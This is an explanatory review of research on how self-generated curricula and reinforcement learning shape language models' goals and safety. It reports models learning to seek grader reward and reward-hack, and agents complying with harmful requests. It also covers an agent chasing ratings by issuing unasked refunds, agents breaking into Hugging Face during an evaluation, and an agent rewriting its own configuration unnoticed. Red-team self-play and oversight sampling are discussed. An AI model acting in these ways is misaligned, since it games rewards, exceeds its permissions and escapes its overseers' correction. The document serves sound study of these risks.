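Leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded in both conditions, so a model that followed leadership would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. The late version followed the grader closely, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. Before reading any of the invented documents, it also broke the promise about 87% of the time. It could evidently behave honestly, but did so consistently only when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

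The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its earlier level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. Both copies had read about honesty, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

A second set of tests used preferences with no moral weight, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little or not at all. Later versions of the model were therefore not simply more inclined to act on whatever the documents contained.

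Learning to cheat appears to have a similar effect. The researchers compared OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to reward-hack. Reversing the belief about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating copy's by 86.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. It bears less directly on the argument about variety, because the researchers followed one run over time and did not compare a narrow set of tasks with a broad one. The trend might come from variety, from flaws in particular graders, or just from the amount of training.

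Meinke, who worked on the study, believes that current models have generally become reward-seekers, and that this explains some behaviour no grader ever rewarded. His example is the AI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, and that the agents arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If he is right, the choice of training tasks can affect how models behave far outside those tasks.

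### A model that did not become a reward-seeker

Outsiders can run the same kind of test on OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published versions from before and after RLVR. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying to repeat the o3 study on OLMo 3 as part of an AI safety training course and not finding the effect.

A single course project is limited evidence, and a null result can mean that the invented documents failed to change the model's beliefs. The result still counts against the idea that any substantial amount of RLVR produces a reward-seeker. OLMo 3 and o3 differ in starting model, tasks and training scale, and any of these could explain why one changed and the other didn't.

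RLVR made OLMo more likely to mention that it may be in an evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32B model that differ only in about three additional weeks of RLVR, and the later one makes such remarks about twice as often. The remarks were almost absent during pretraining, at about 1%, became more common when the model learned from worked examples, largely disappeared when it trained on preferences between answers, and returned with RLVR. A model can notice a test without acting to please its grader, but it can hardly please the grader on purpose without noticing the test in some way.

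## Measured effects on safety and on learned goals

At step 132 of an Absolute Zero run, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a plan for its next training task: an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function that would confuse other models. The stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They mention several such passages from the Llama model and call them occasional, but give no rate and print only this one.

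Most of the passage restates the assignment. The proposer's instructions ask for a difficult "I.Q. test", and its reward is highest when the solver almost always fails. A plan to baffle machines is therefore roughly what the researchers asked for, though the wording is menacing. The model added the remark about less intelligent humans itself, but it made up other things too. In another published response, it had to work out whether the word "cookie" begins with "code". It made up the value "codecandide" for one of the variables and concluded that the program outputs both True and False. Statements from a model this easily confused are poor evidence of its aims.

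One passage doesn't show what a model reliably aims at, and this one led the model only to write a Python puzzle. The evidence would be stronger if such text became more common during training on a fixed set of prompts and the model acted differently when the text appeared. The passage still deserves some attention because, if the puzzle earned a good reward, the update also made the sentence about outsmarting humans more probable.

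### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how self-improvement affects the safety of AI systems. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and they looked for it in systems that change their own parameters, memory, tools or workflow. Only parameter changes involve training in the sense of the previous sections.

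The researchers compared the Absolute Zero models released by Zhao and colleagues with their starting models on four collections of harmful requests. HarmBench contains 400 requests, HEx-PHI 300, SALAD-Bench about 21,300, and RedCode-Gen 160. The RedCode-Gen requests are all for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judging model rated safe. For RedCode-Gen, which they used only with the Coder models, it gives the percentage of requests that those models refused.

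| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. Some of the drops, such as the ordinary 7B model's 4.5 points on HarmBench (18 requests), are small enough to be chance if taken alone. But SALAD-Bench is so large that chance can't explain a fall of six points, and on RedCode-Gen the 7B Coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to one.

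On HEx-PHI, a response counts as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five scores, so even a garbled or half-finished answer can count as safe without being a refusal. Absolute Zero starts from models that have had only pretraining, and some of their safe answers may have been bad answers rather than refusals. If training makes such a model better at answering questions, its safety score can drop even though it is no more willing to help with harmful requests. This explanation works less well for RedCode-Gen, where only a clear refusal counts as safe and where the scores fell most.

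Shao and colleagues reran the self-training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps to see how the decline develops. The smoothed curves slope downward for both models, so the decline seems to be gradual.

They also tested AgentGen, in which a language model invents environments and writes planning tasks set in them, and an agent learns from worked solutions to those tasks. The agent started as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, so it avoids the problem with purely pretrained models. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases for agents that use tools, the agent behaved safely less often after this training than before.

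SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, and a separate curriculum generator sets it harder tasks as it improves. Shao and colleagues compared it with its starting model on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents. The share of outcomes rated unsafe under the test's rules rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose in eight of the ten task categories, stayed at zero for social media, and fell in tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Each category had about 14 tasks, so the category figures are rough.

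Some of the increase probably comes from skill. SEAgent's success rate in a word processor had risen from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent needs to be able to edit documents to do much harm with them. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whatever the outcome, and this rate also rose in most situations. In one test, a user asked for help hiding a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The trained agent opened an image editor and started the task, whereas the earlier agent explicitly refused harmful instructions. Training also raised the unsafe rate on phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, from 18.2% to 71.4%. Avoiding these websites takes caution more than skill with software.

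### Self-written tasks or training in general?

Shao and colleagues looked for harmful material in the tasks and solutions that the 7B Coder model produced during self-play and found only ordinary programming, which suggests that the model did not learn to write ransomware from those tasks.

Shao and colleagues then collected the problems that the self-play model had solved correctly and used them to train a fresh copy of the starting model by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The copy's HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the self-play model. Reinforcement learning is not necessary for the decline, and in this case it lowered the score less than imitation did. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to get better at the task is the main cause.

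Both models trained on self-written problems, however, and the study had no comparison model trained on problems written by people, so the results can't show whether it matters who writes the tasks. If the same Coder model also lost seven points on HarmBench after training on textbook exercises, the drop would not be specific to self-proposed tasks.

Shao and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data are harmless. Absolute Zero's rewards could also weaken safety, because every task calls for an answer, a response in the wrong format loses a full point, and no task rewards the model for declining. Training on human-written programming problems would normally share all of these features.

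A rough comparison would not need new training, because Zhao and colleagues' comparison included models that started from the same Qwen2.5 Coder 7B and trained on human-curated programming tasks. Running HarmBench and RedCode-Gen on those models would give a first idea of how much of the decline self-proposed tasks could explain. The training methods also differ in other ways, so a proper experiment would keep the algorithm, the number of steps and the answer format the same and change only the source of the tasks.

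Self-written tasks could still be worse than a fixed set of problems. People can check that a fixed set includes problems that reward caution, but an Absolute Zero proposer is unlikely to write any because it gets no reward for doing so.

### Lost refusals and new goals

Most of the results on self-training show that a model has lost a safeguard, but not that it has learned a new goal. A model that writes ransomware when a user asks for it is doing what the user wants, and the benchmarks don't test whether it would do anything similar unasked. To show a new goal, an experiment has to put the model in varied situations where the suspected goal and the intended one call for different actions, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

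Lost refusals are also partly reversible. Shao and colleagues further trained the ordinary 7B model to prefer the safe response in each of 1,000 pairs. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. This fits a weakened habit of refusing better than a new goal, although HarmBench scores aren't really enough to distinguish the two.

SEAgent's behaviour is harder to classify. When it clicks on a phishing link, it may no longer notice the danger, or it may have learned to finish the task regardless. Shao and colleagues suggest that self-improvement strengthens the agent's focus on finishing the task until it neglects safety. If so, the agent has learned something closer to a goal, but testing this would require situations in which finishing the task conflicts with serving the user.

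Their experiments with memory come closer to such a test, although they did not change any parameters. The researchers gave a customer-service agent records in which refunds nearly always earned high ratings and explanations of company policy earned low ones. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund and justified it by the 99.5% success rate in its records. It was pursuing ratings at the company's expense when the customer needed only a sentence of information. Agents with an empty memory never behaved unsafely in these tests. However, the researchers had written the records to encourage the shortcut, and telling agents to use them only as reference material reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

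### Levels that expose the wrong goal

A generated curriculum can also correct a wrong goal if the generator looks for situations in which that goal does badly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that earns a point for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". They call a maze "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal in it can lose reward, which here mostly means that the cheese is not in the corner.

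Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner misses the cheese in those mazes and loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can end with the corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, let total reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops within ε of the best possible average. Whenever α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and does badly once distinguishing levels become common. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so training may still find a better one.

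Their second theorem replaces the fixed set of levels with an opponent that picks levels to maximize regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the policy gets. If V(π; Λ) is policy π's average reward on a distribution of levels Λ, and G(π; Λ) is its average regret there, then

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{new}}) - \varepsilon$$

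for every new distribution Λ_new over the same levels. The reason is simple. An opponent facing the corner-seeking mouse would serve up nothing but mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret would jump from 0.01 to nearly 1. A policy with low regret against the worst possible selection of levels must have low regret on every level, and so on any mixture of them. In the basic theorem, the policy can see the whole level, so a policy with zero regret exists and training has something to aim for.

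Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. The third has keys and chests, and the mouse is rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumber keys in most training levels, so the mouse may learn to hoard keys even when it needs only a few.

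Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to teach the right goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, but they did not try smaller shares. The regret-based methods started from the same random levels and kept returning to those on which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner world, they all taught the right goal with only 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version also made small changes to useful levels and used a route-finding program to calculate the best possible score. It worked in all three worlds even when one random level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

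Outside a simulation, nobody can usually calculate the best possible score, so one version estimated it from the mouse's best score so far on that level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the key world, because a mouse that hoards keys rarely opens the few chests by luck. Its best score stays low, its regret looks small, and the generator moves on to other levels. When no training level was distinguishing and the generator's small changes couldn't create one, the mouse learned the wrong goal. The method worked from the same starting point once the changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

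Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior. This limits how much regret-based training can help language models. In the maze experiments, reaching the cheese earns a point wherever the cheese is. Reward-seeking in a language model, however, gains an advantage mainly on tasks that the grader scores wrongly. A reward-seeker has zero regret on those tasks because it already gets the highest score available, so a generator trained to find high-regret tasks would not be rewarded for proposing them. The method could help with a model that has learned a crude substitute for what the grader rewards, but it can't correct the grader's errors.

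### A model that attacks itself

Self-play can also be used to train models for safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, named after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a simple request, such as one for a program that deletes government files, so that the harmful purpose is harder to spot. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and responds.

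Separate classifiers judge whether the request was harmful, whether the response was, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses the same amount. The attacker also earns reward for keeping the request's original purpose, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

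If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also receives harmless requests, such as one for a program that reads public government files, and tries to make them look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse.

Liu and colleagues show that if the simplest version of this game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender would never give a harmful response, as judged by a reward model that scores refusals at zero and harmful responses below zero. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any request still drew a harmful response, the attacker could gain by sending that request every time, so the game would not be at equilibrium. This result guarantees safety only by the reward model's standards, and training real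 models may never reach an equilibrium.

In experiments on five Llama and Qwen models, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed defender let the attacker settle on a few reliable themes, such as disinformation campaigns, much as R-Zero's proposer settled on a few templates. On models already trained on human preferences, self-play cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95%, the best result across 14 safety tests.

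Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks, which is the kind of comparison the misevolution study lacks. Those defenders were substantially less robust than the ones trained against a changing attacker. Self-generated tasks therefore don't make a model less safe by themselves. In Self-RedTeam they made it safer, because the reward covered harmful responses and needless refusals, neither of which is in Absolute Zero's reward. People also had more influence over the tasks, because they supplied the original requests and the classifiers.

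Training on the game reward alone could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers optionally also trained it to imitate its own earlier responses.

### Training for beneficial traits

Self-RedTeam trains a model to handle attacks and tests it mostly on other attacks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried something broader, using situations that OpenAI researchers had designed. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and helpfulness than a model that had used the same amount of computation. It was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts.

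The most relevant result for self-proposed training came from a version that practised beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health but also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. The same kind of transfer may have worsened the behaviour of Absolute Zero's models, which practised only on programs and then complied more often with harmful requests of other kinds.

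OpenAI's researchers chose both the situations and the rewards, so their study doesn't show that a proposer would come up with suitable situations by itself. But a small amount of this data was enough for broad gains, which suggests that developers could reserve part of every batch for such situations as a precaution and let the model write the rest. Shao and colleagues added their safety examples only after self-training had finished, and recovered most of the loss on HarmBench. Mixing the examples in from the start might prevent more of the loss, but the right share could change during a run as the proposer moves on to tasks that do more to weaken safe behavior.

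## Does the designer lose hold of what is rewarded?

Reserving part of every batch for hand-picked situations would give developers some control over a curriculum that the model otherwise writes. Whether they need such a measure depends on how much control they lose in the first place. The argument that they lose a great deal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The mix of training tasks affects which traits spread.
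2. In self-proposed training, the learner sets that mix.
3. So the designer no longer sets which traits spread.

### Do the tasks matter that much?

The Cambridge experiment with hints, in which the reward stayed the same and only the tasks varied, supports the first premise. But the mix of tasks doesn't fully determine which traits spread, since a trait that raises reward on every task will spread under any mix.

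A comment in *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a 2025 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which researchers trained a model with RLVR on one or two questions, repeated for up to 2,000 steps, and got results close to those from 1,000 to 8,000 different questions. If that holds generally, inventing large numbers of tasks matters less for a model's skills than the designers of proposers assume. The study provides little evidence about traits, though. One repeated question is an extreme mix of tasks, and any habit that happens to help with it would earn reward thousands of times.

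### Who sets what

Zhao and colleagues state the second premise as strongly as any critic. In Absolute Zero, they write, "the learning task and goal distribution is not predefined by any external supervisor", because the learner generates all its own tasks and goals. They present this as an advantage because people may be unable to set useful tasks for a system that has surpassed them, but a program could still check its answers.

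The statement is true of individual tasks but misleading about the range they come from, because the same researchers decided that every task would be one of three kinds of question about a Python program. The table compares Absolute Zero with four other systems that generate tasks, including Cowsik and colleagues' pretraining from random numbers, and with Zhong's experiment in letting a model choose its own reward.

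| System | Form of the tasks | Individual tasks | What counts as correct | Task-writer's reward | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Designers: obstacle courses | Random changes, then the designers' filter | Designers: scoring formula | None | Designers: flat ground, untrained walker |
| Absolute Zero | Designers: questions about programs | Model | Python, under the designers' rules | Designers: solver's failure rate | Designers: pretrained model |
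| R-Zero | Designers: mathematics in words | Model | Model: majority vote | Designers: agreement near 50% | Designers: pretrained model |
| SCOPE | Designers: open-ended tasks based on documents | Model | Frozen copy of the model, plus the designers' length rule | Designers: average score near 0.5 | Designers: pretrained model |
| Zero-data pretraining | Designers: programs for a minimal computer | Model | The program's actual output | Designers: link to the learner's recent progress | Designers: random parameters |
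| Self-reward runs | Zhong: questions, mostly about the model | Zhong: 2,400 fixed prompts | Model: rating from 0 to 9 | None | Zhong: finished chat model |

People chose the form of the tasks in every case, though some forms constrain a proposer much more than others. POET, for example, can only propose terrains. Cowsik and colleagues picked a universal machine because it imposes little structure of its own, so their proposer can in principle search every process a computer can carry out.

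R-Zero leaves its designers less control over what is rewarded than Absolute Zero does, because its model both writes the questions and judges the answers. Zhong chose all the tasks but gave up control of how answers were judged. The resulting models had very different personas, so a designer can lose control of what training rewards even when the learner chooses none of the tasks.

Even when a model writes the tasks, training may have little effect on which ones it writes. Absolute Zero kept most of its gain when the proposer received no training. In that version, pretraining and the researchers' prompts largely determined the tasks. In SCOPE, however, Kwan and colleagues found that a frozen proposer failed to produce tasks worth learning from, so what the proposer learned during the run mattered.

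Later systems may give the model more control. In Absolute Zero, people wrote the step that turns a proposal into a question with a correct answer, and Python carries it out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to define this step itself. It could then influence which answers count as correct, and the case that the designer loses control of what is rewarded would be much stronger.

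### Indirect control

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Let c stand for all the rules people write, including the task types, the filters and both reward formulas. At step t, the mix of tasks D_t depends on these rules and on the model's current parameters θ_t. The next parameters depend on all three:

$$D_t = g(\theta_t, c), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = h(\theta_t, D_t, c)$$

Designers choose the starting parameters θ₀ and the rules c, which, apart from chance, determine every later mix of tasks and every trait that spreads. Designers therefore still set which traits spread, but indirectly, through a long chain of updates (500 in Absolute Zero) whose result nobody can work out without running them. The argument that designers lose hold of what is rewarded needs the further premise that such indirect influence is too weak or too erratic to count as control.

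In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) take seriously the possibility that the designer loses hold of what is rewarded. They compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives and lets others decide what to produce. They distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and the incentives that the resulting agents come to follow.

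In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about what will eventually lead to the desired result. Rewarding survival and reproduction, as evolution did, would have been a very roundabout way to create intelligence if that had been the goal. Evolution did produce intelligent humans, but they have desires of their own and use birth control, even though evolution rewarded reproduction.

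Absolute Zero falls between these cases. The researchers want right answers and reward the solver directly for them. They reward the proposer for tasks the solver often fails, guessing that practice on such tasks will improve the solver's reasoning.

Designers can also revise that guess. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a method that changes only the proposer's reward, basing it on where a task moves the solver. The verifier is still a program, Python for coding tasks and the proof checker Lean 4 for theorems. In the earlier example with two families of tasks, switching from Absolute Zero's proposer reward to R-Zero's made the unwanted trait spread about a quarter as fast. Designers can therefore influence traits through the proposer's reward, but to do so deliberately they need to know which way a change will push a trait.

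Ecoffet and colleagues point out that attempts to steer complex systems have a mixed record. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. The researchers therefore recommend studying control in systems where little is at stake. They suggest, for example, training a controller that is given an exact objective and sets an open-ended system's incentives to achieve it. If even that failed, designers with vaguer objectives could hardly expect to do better.

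### How far ahead designers can see

Designers lose more of their ability to foresee what training will reward. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. On the definition they adopt, such a system must keep producing novelty:

$$\forall\, t < t' \;\; \exists\, t^* > t' : \quad \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})]$$

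M_t is what an observer has learned by time t, A_{t'} is something the system produces later, and L measures how badly the observer predicts it. For any later product, there is a still later one that is harder to predict from M_t. If the products are training tasks, someone who approves the first thousand can't assume the hundred-thousandth will be similar.

The definition also requires the system to be learnable, which means that observers predict its later products better the more of the earlier ones they have seen. Designers who keep reading the tasks should therefore be better at predicting later ones than designers who only approve the set-up at the start.

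Most current loops for language models don't meet this definition, because their proposers stop producing new kinds of tasks. Most people could predict R-Zero's next question after reading enough of its questions about Sarah's cookies. Unpredictable tasks can also be harmless, as POET's terrains were.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what an ordinary reinforcement learner will do, and that open-ended systems have no fixed reward. Absolute Zero is closer to an ordinary learner in this respect, because its two reward formulas stay the same during a run.

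Clune raised a similar worry in 2019 about AI-generating algorithms. He thought an AI produced by such an algorithm would be less likely to share human values than one people had built piece by piece. For example, researchers might copy evolution by creating a simulated world of ruthless competition. This could produce intelligence sooner but also favour violence and deception, and the researchers might not realize what behaviour they were rewarding. Clune still supported the research because he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, and thought society would pursue this path anyway if it proved to be the fastest.

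His example applies only loosely to Absolute Zero, which automates the choice of tasks but not the architecture or the learning algorithm. The proposer earns reward when the solver fails, but it can affect the solver only by giving it Python puzzles.

People couldn't foresee every result of training even when they chose the tasks themselves. DeepSeek's researchers had selected every question, and the model's habit of stopping to reconsider still surprised them. Zhong's runs diverged even though their prompts were identical. Letting a model propose tasks adds to this uncertainty. A learner aware of its own training could add more, since it might favour tasks that preserve its existing goals.

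### Refusing a bad task

Designers can still reject any task or stop the run, but there are so many tasks to read that this veto is hard to use. Absolute Zero collects 192 proposals per step, or 96,000 in a full run. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

Reading a random 1% of the proposals would take two working days. If one task in a hundred were of some harmful kind, the reader would almost certainly see one. If it were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing one would be about 62%.

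Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could filter what a system passes on to its next round, but concede that human oversight doesn't scale well. They also propose layers of oversight, in which automatic monitors that use little compute check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more. People may also notice problems late. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People took two weeks to notice the resulting change in behaviour. That agent was not in training, but a training run can also change a model substantially in two weeks.

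The potential harm depends on what the system can do in the meantime. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which argues for open-ended systems, warns that the danger grows when such a system acts immediately on its environment. The paper treats open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests that existing methods for exploring safely and limiting side effects may help. Absolute Zero already has a simple safeguard of this kind, a list of banned Python packages.

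Some bad tasks might look harmless to a reader. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter imagines a proposer discovering tasks that are hard only because the solver is averse to them, such as requests that involve insecure code or are worded in a way that suggests the user has bad intentions. The solver would learn to overcome its aversion. The commenter fears that this would lead to broader misbehavior, because models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also misbehaved in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

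Absolute Zero's formulas would reward the proposer for tasks that the solver could easily do but often refuses. Suppose the solver refuses such a task in six of eight attempts. The system counts refusals as failures, so the proposer gets 0.75, the same as for a difficult puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts. The solver gets 1 point when it complies and answers correctly, and loses at least half a point when it refuses, so training would make refusals rarer. The proposer's reward for that task would then fall, and it would get more by proposing a more distasteful one.

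So far, this is only a possibility. Shao and colleagues looked for harmful material in one model's self-play tasks and found ordinary programming. Their model was also a poor test of the scenario. Before self-play, it refused fewer than a third of requests for malicious code, so a proposer had less to exploit than it would with a chat model that had firmer refusals.

A designer who anticipated the problem could fix it fairly easily by giving the solver a standard way to decline and giving the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver often declines. R-Quest already treats invalid questions in much the same way.

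### Tasks or reward?

In Absolute Zero, designers still write the rules for what counts as a good task and a right answer. Another participant in the thread underestimates this control. The participant finds it very problematic to give an AI so much control over its training, and thinks people are then left mostly with control over its sensors and actuators, which connect it to the physical world.

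One commenter replied in the thread that all current reinforcement learning makes models less aligned by default, regardless of who picks the tasks, because the models learn from a reward signal instead of from human data. A model can find ways to exploit a reward signal, which the commenter thinks is probably the most dangerous difference between the two kinds of training.

CoinRun supports part of this reply. People chose where to put the coin in the training levels and the reward was correct, but the agents still learned the wrong goal. The misevolution study complicates the reply, because when Shao and colleagues trained a model to imitate solutions from self-play, without any reward, its safety score fell further than with reinforcement learning. But another model had written those solutions, so the result doesn't show whether learning from human data would have been safer.

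The two explanations are compatible. Reward reinforces traits, and the tasks help determine which ones. Some of the problem would therefore remain if the designer only took back the choice of tasks from the learner or only corrected the reward.

The same commenter doesn't expect self-proposed training to have much effect on methods that supervise a model from the outside. One such method is to have a second model monitor the first and plant a few test cases among the real ones. If the commenter is right, people can still catch bad behaviour after training even if they missed the tasks that caused it.

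One commenter in the thread argues that people don't know what they want from an AI precisely enough to write it as code. If so, a designer could set every rule and still reward the wrong thing. The thread also contains a more hopeful idea. Absolute Zero turns what a model already knows about code into practice and reward, and a similar loop might do the same with what the model knows about human preferences. People would then need to decide which of the model's judgements to trust.

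### Goals that arise and goals that builders can choose

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible. It doesn't cover how many different goals a training method tends to produce, or how many a builder can produce on purpose. A new method can increase the number of goals that training tends to produce while reducing the number a builder can produce on purpose.

Clune thinks AI-generating algorithms would produce a much wider variety of minds than manual construction, which is limited by human imagination. He also expects people to have less control over the values of those minds.

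Suppose one method lets a builder aim for any of three goals and succeed 95% of the time. A second method produces 60 different goals, but the builder can't reliably choose any of them, because no settings make any one goal more than 10% likely. Zhong's runs look somewhat like the second method, although a persona is not the same as a goal, and Zhong did not try to steer the runs towards particular personas.

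A builder doesn't always need one particular goal. If all 60 are harmless, it matters little which one arises. If a few are dangerous, the builder needs to make those few very unlikely, which may be easier than selecting one of the 60.

Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in goals that designers did not choose. They attribute much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, to humanity's ability to go beyond the incentives of evolution. An AI that goes beyond the incentives of its training could therefore be desirable, but it would be a gamble, because people might hate the direction it takes. The odds might be better if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is correct, since humans and AI could then reach the same moral conclusions by reasoning.

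Generated tasks can also give designers more choice. In the maze experiments, the strongest regret-based generator needed far fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training to teach the right goal. However, it relied on a correct reward and a program that could calculate the best possible score, and designers of language-model curricula rarely have either outside areas such as mathematics and programming.
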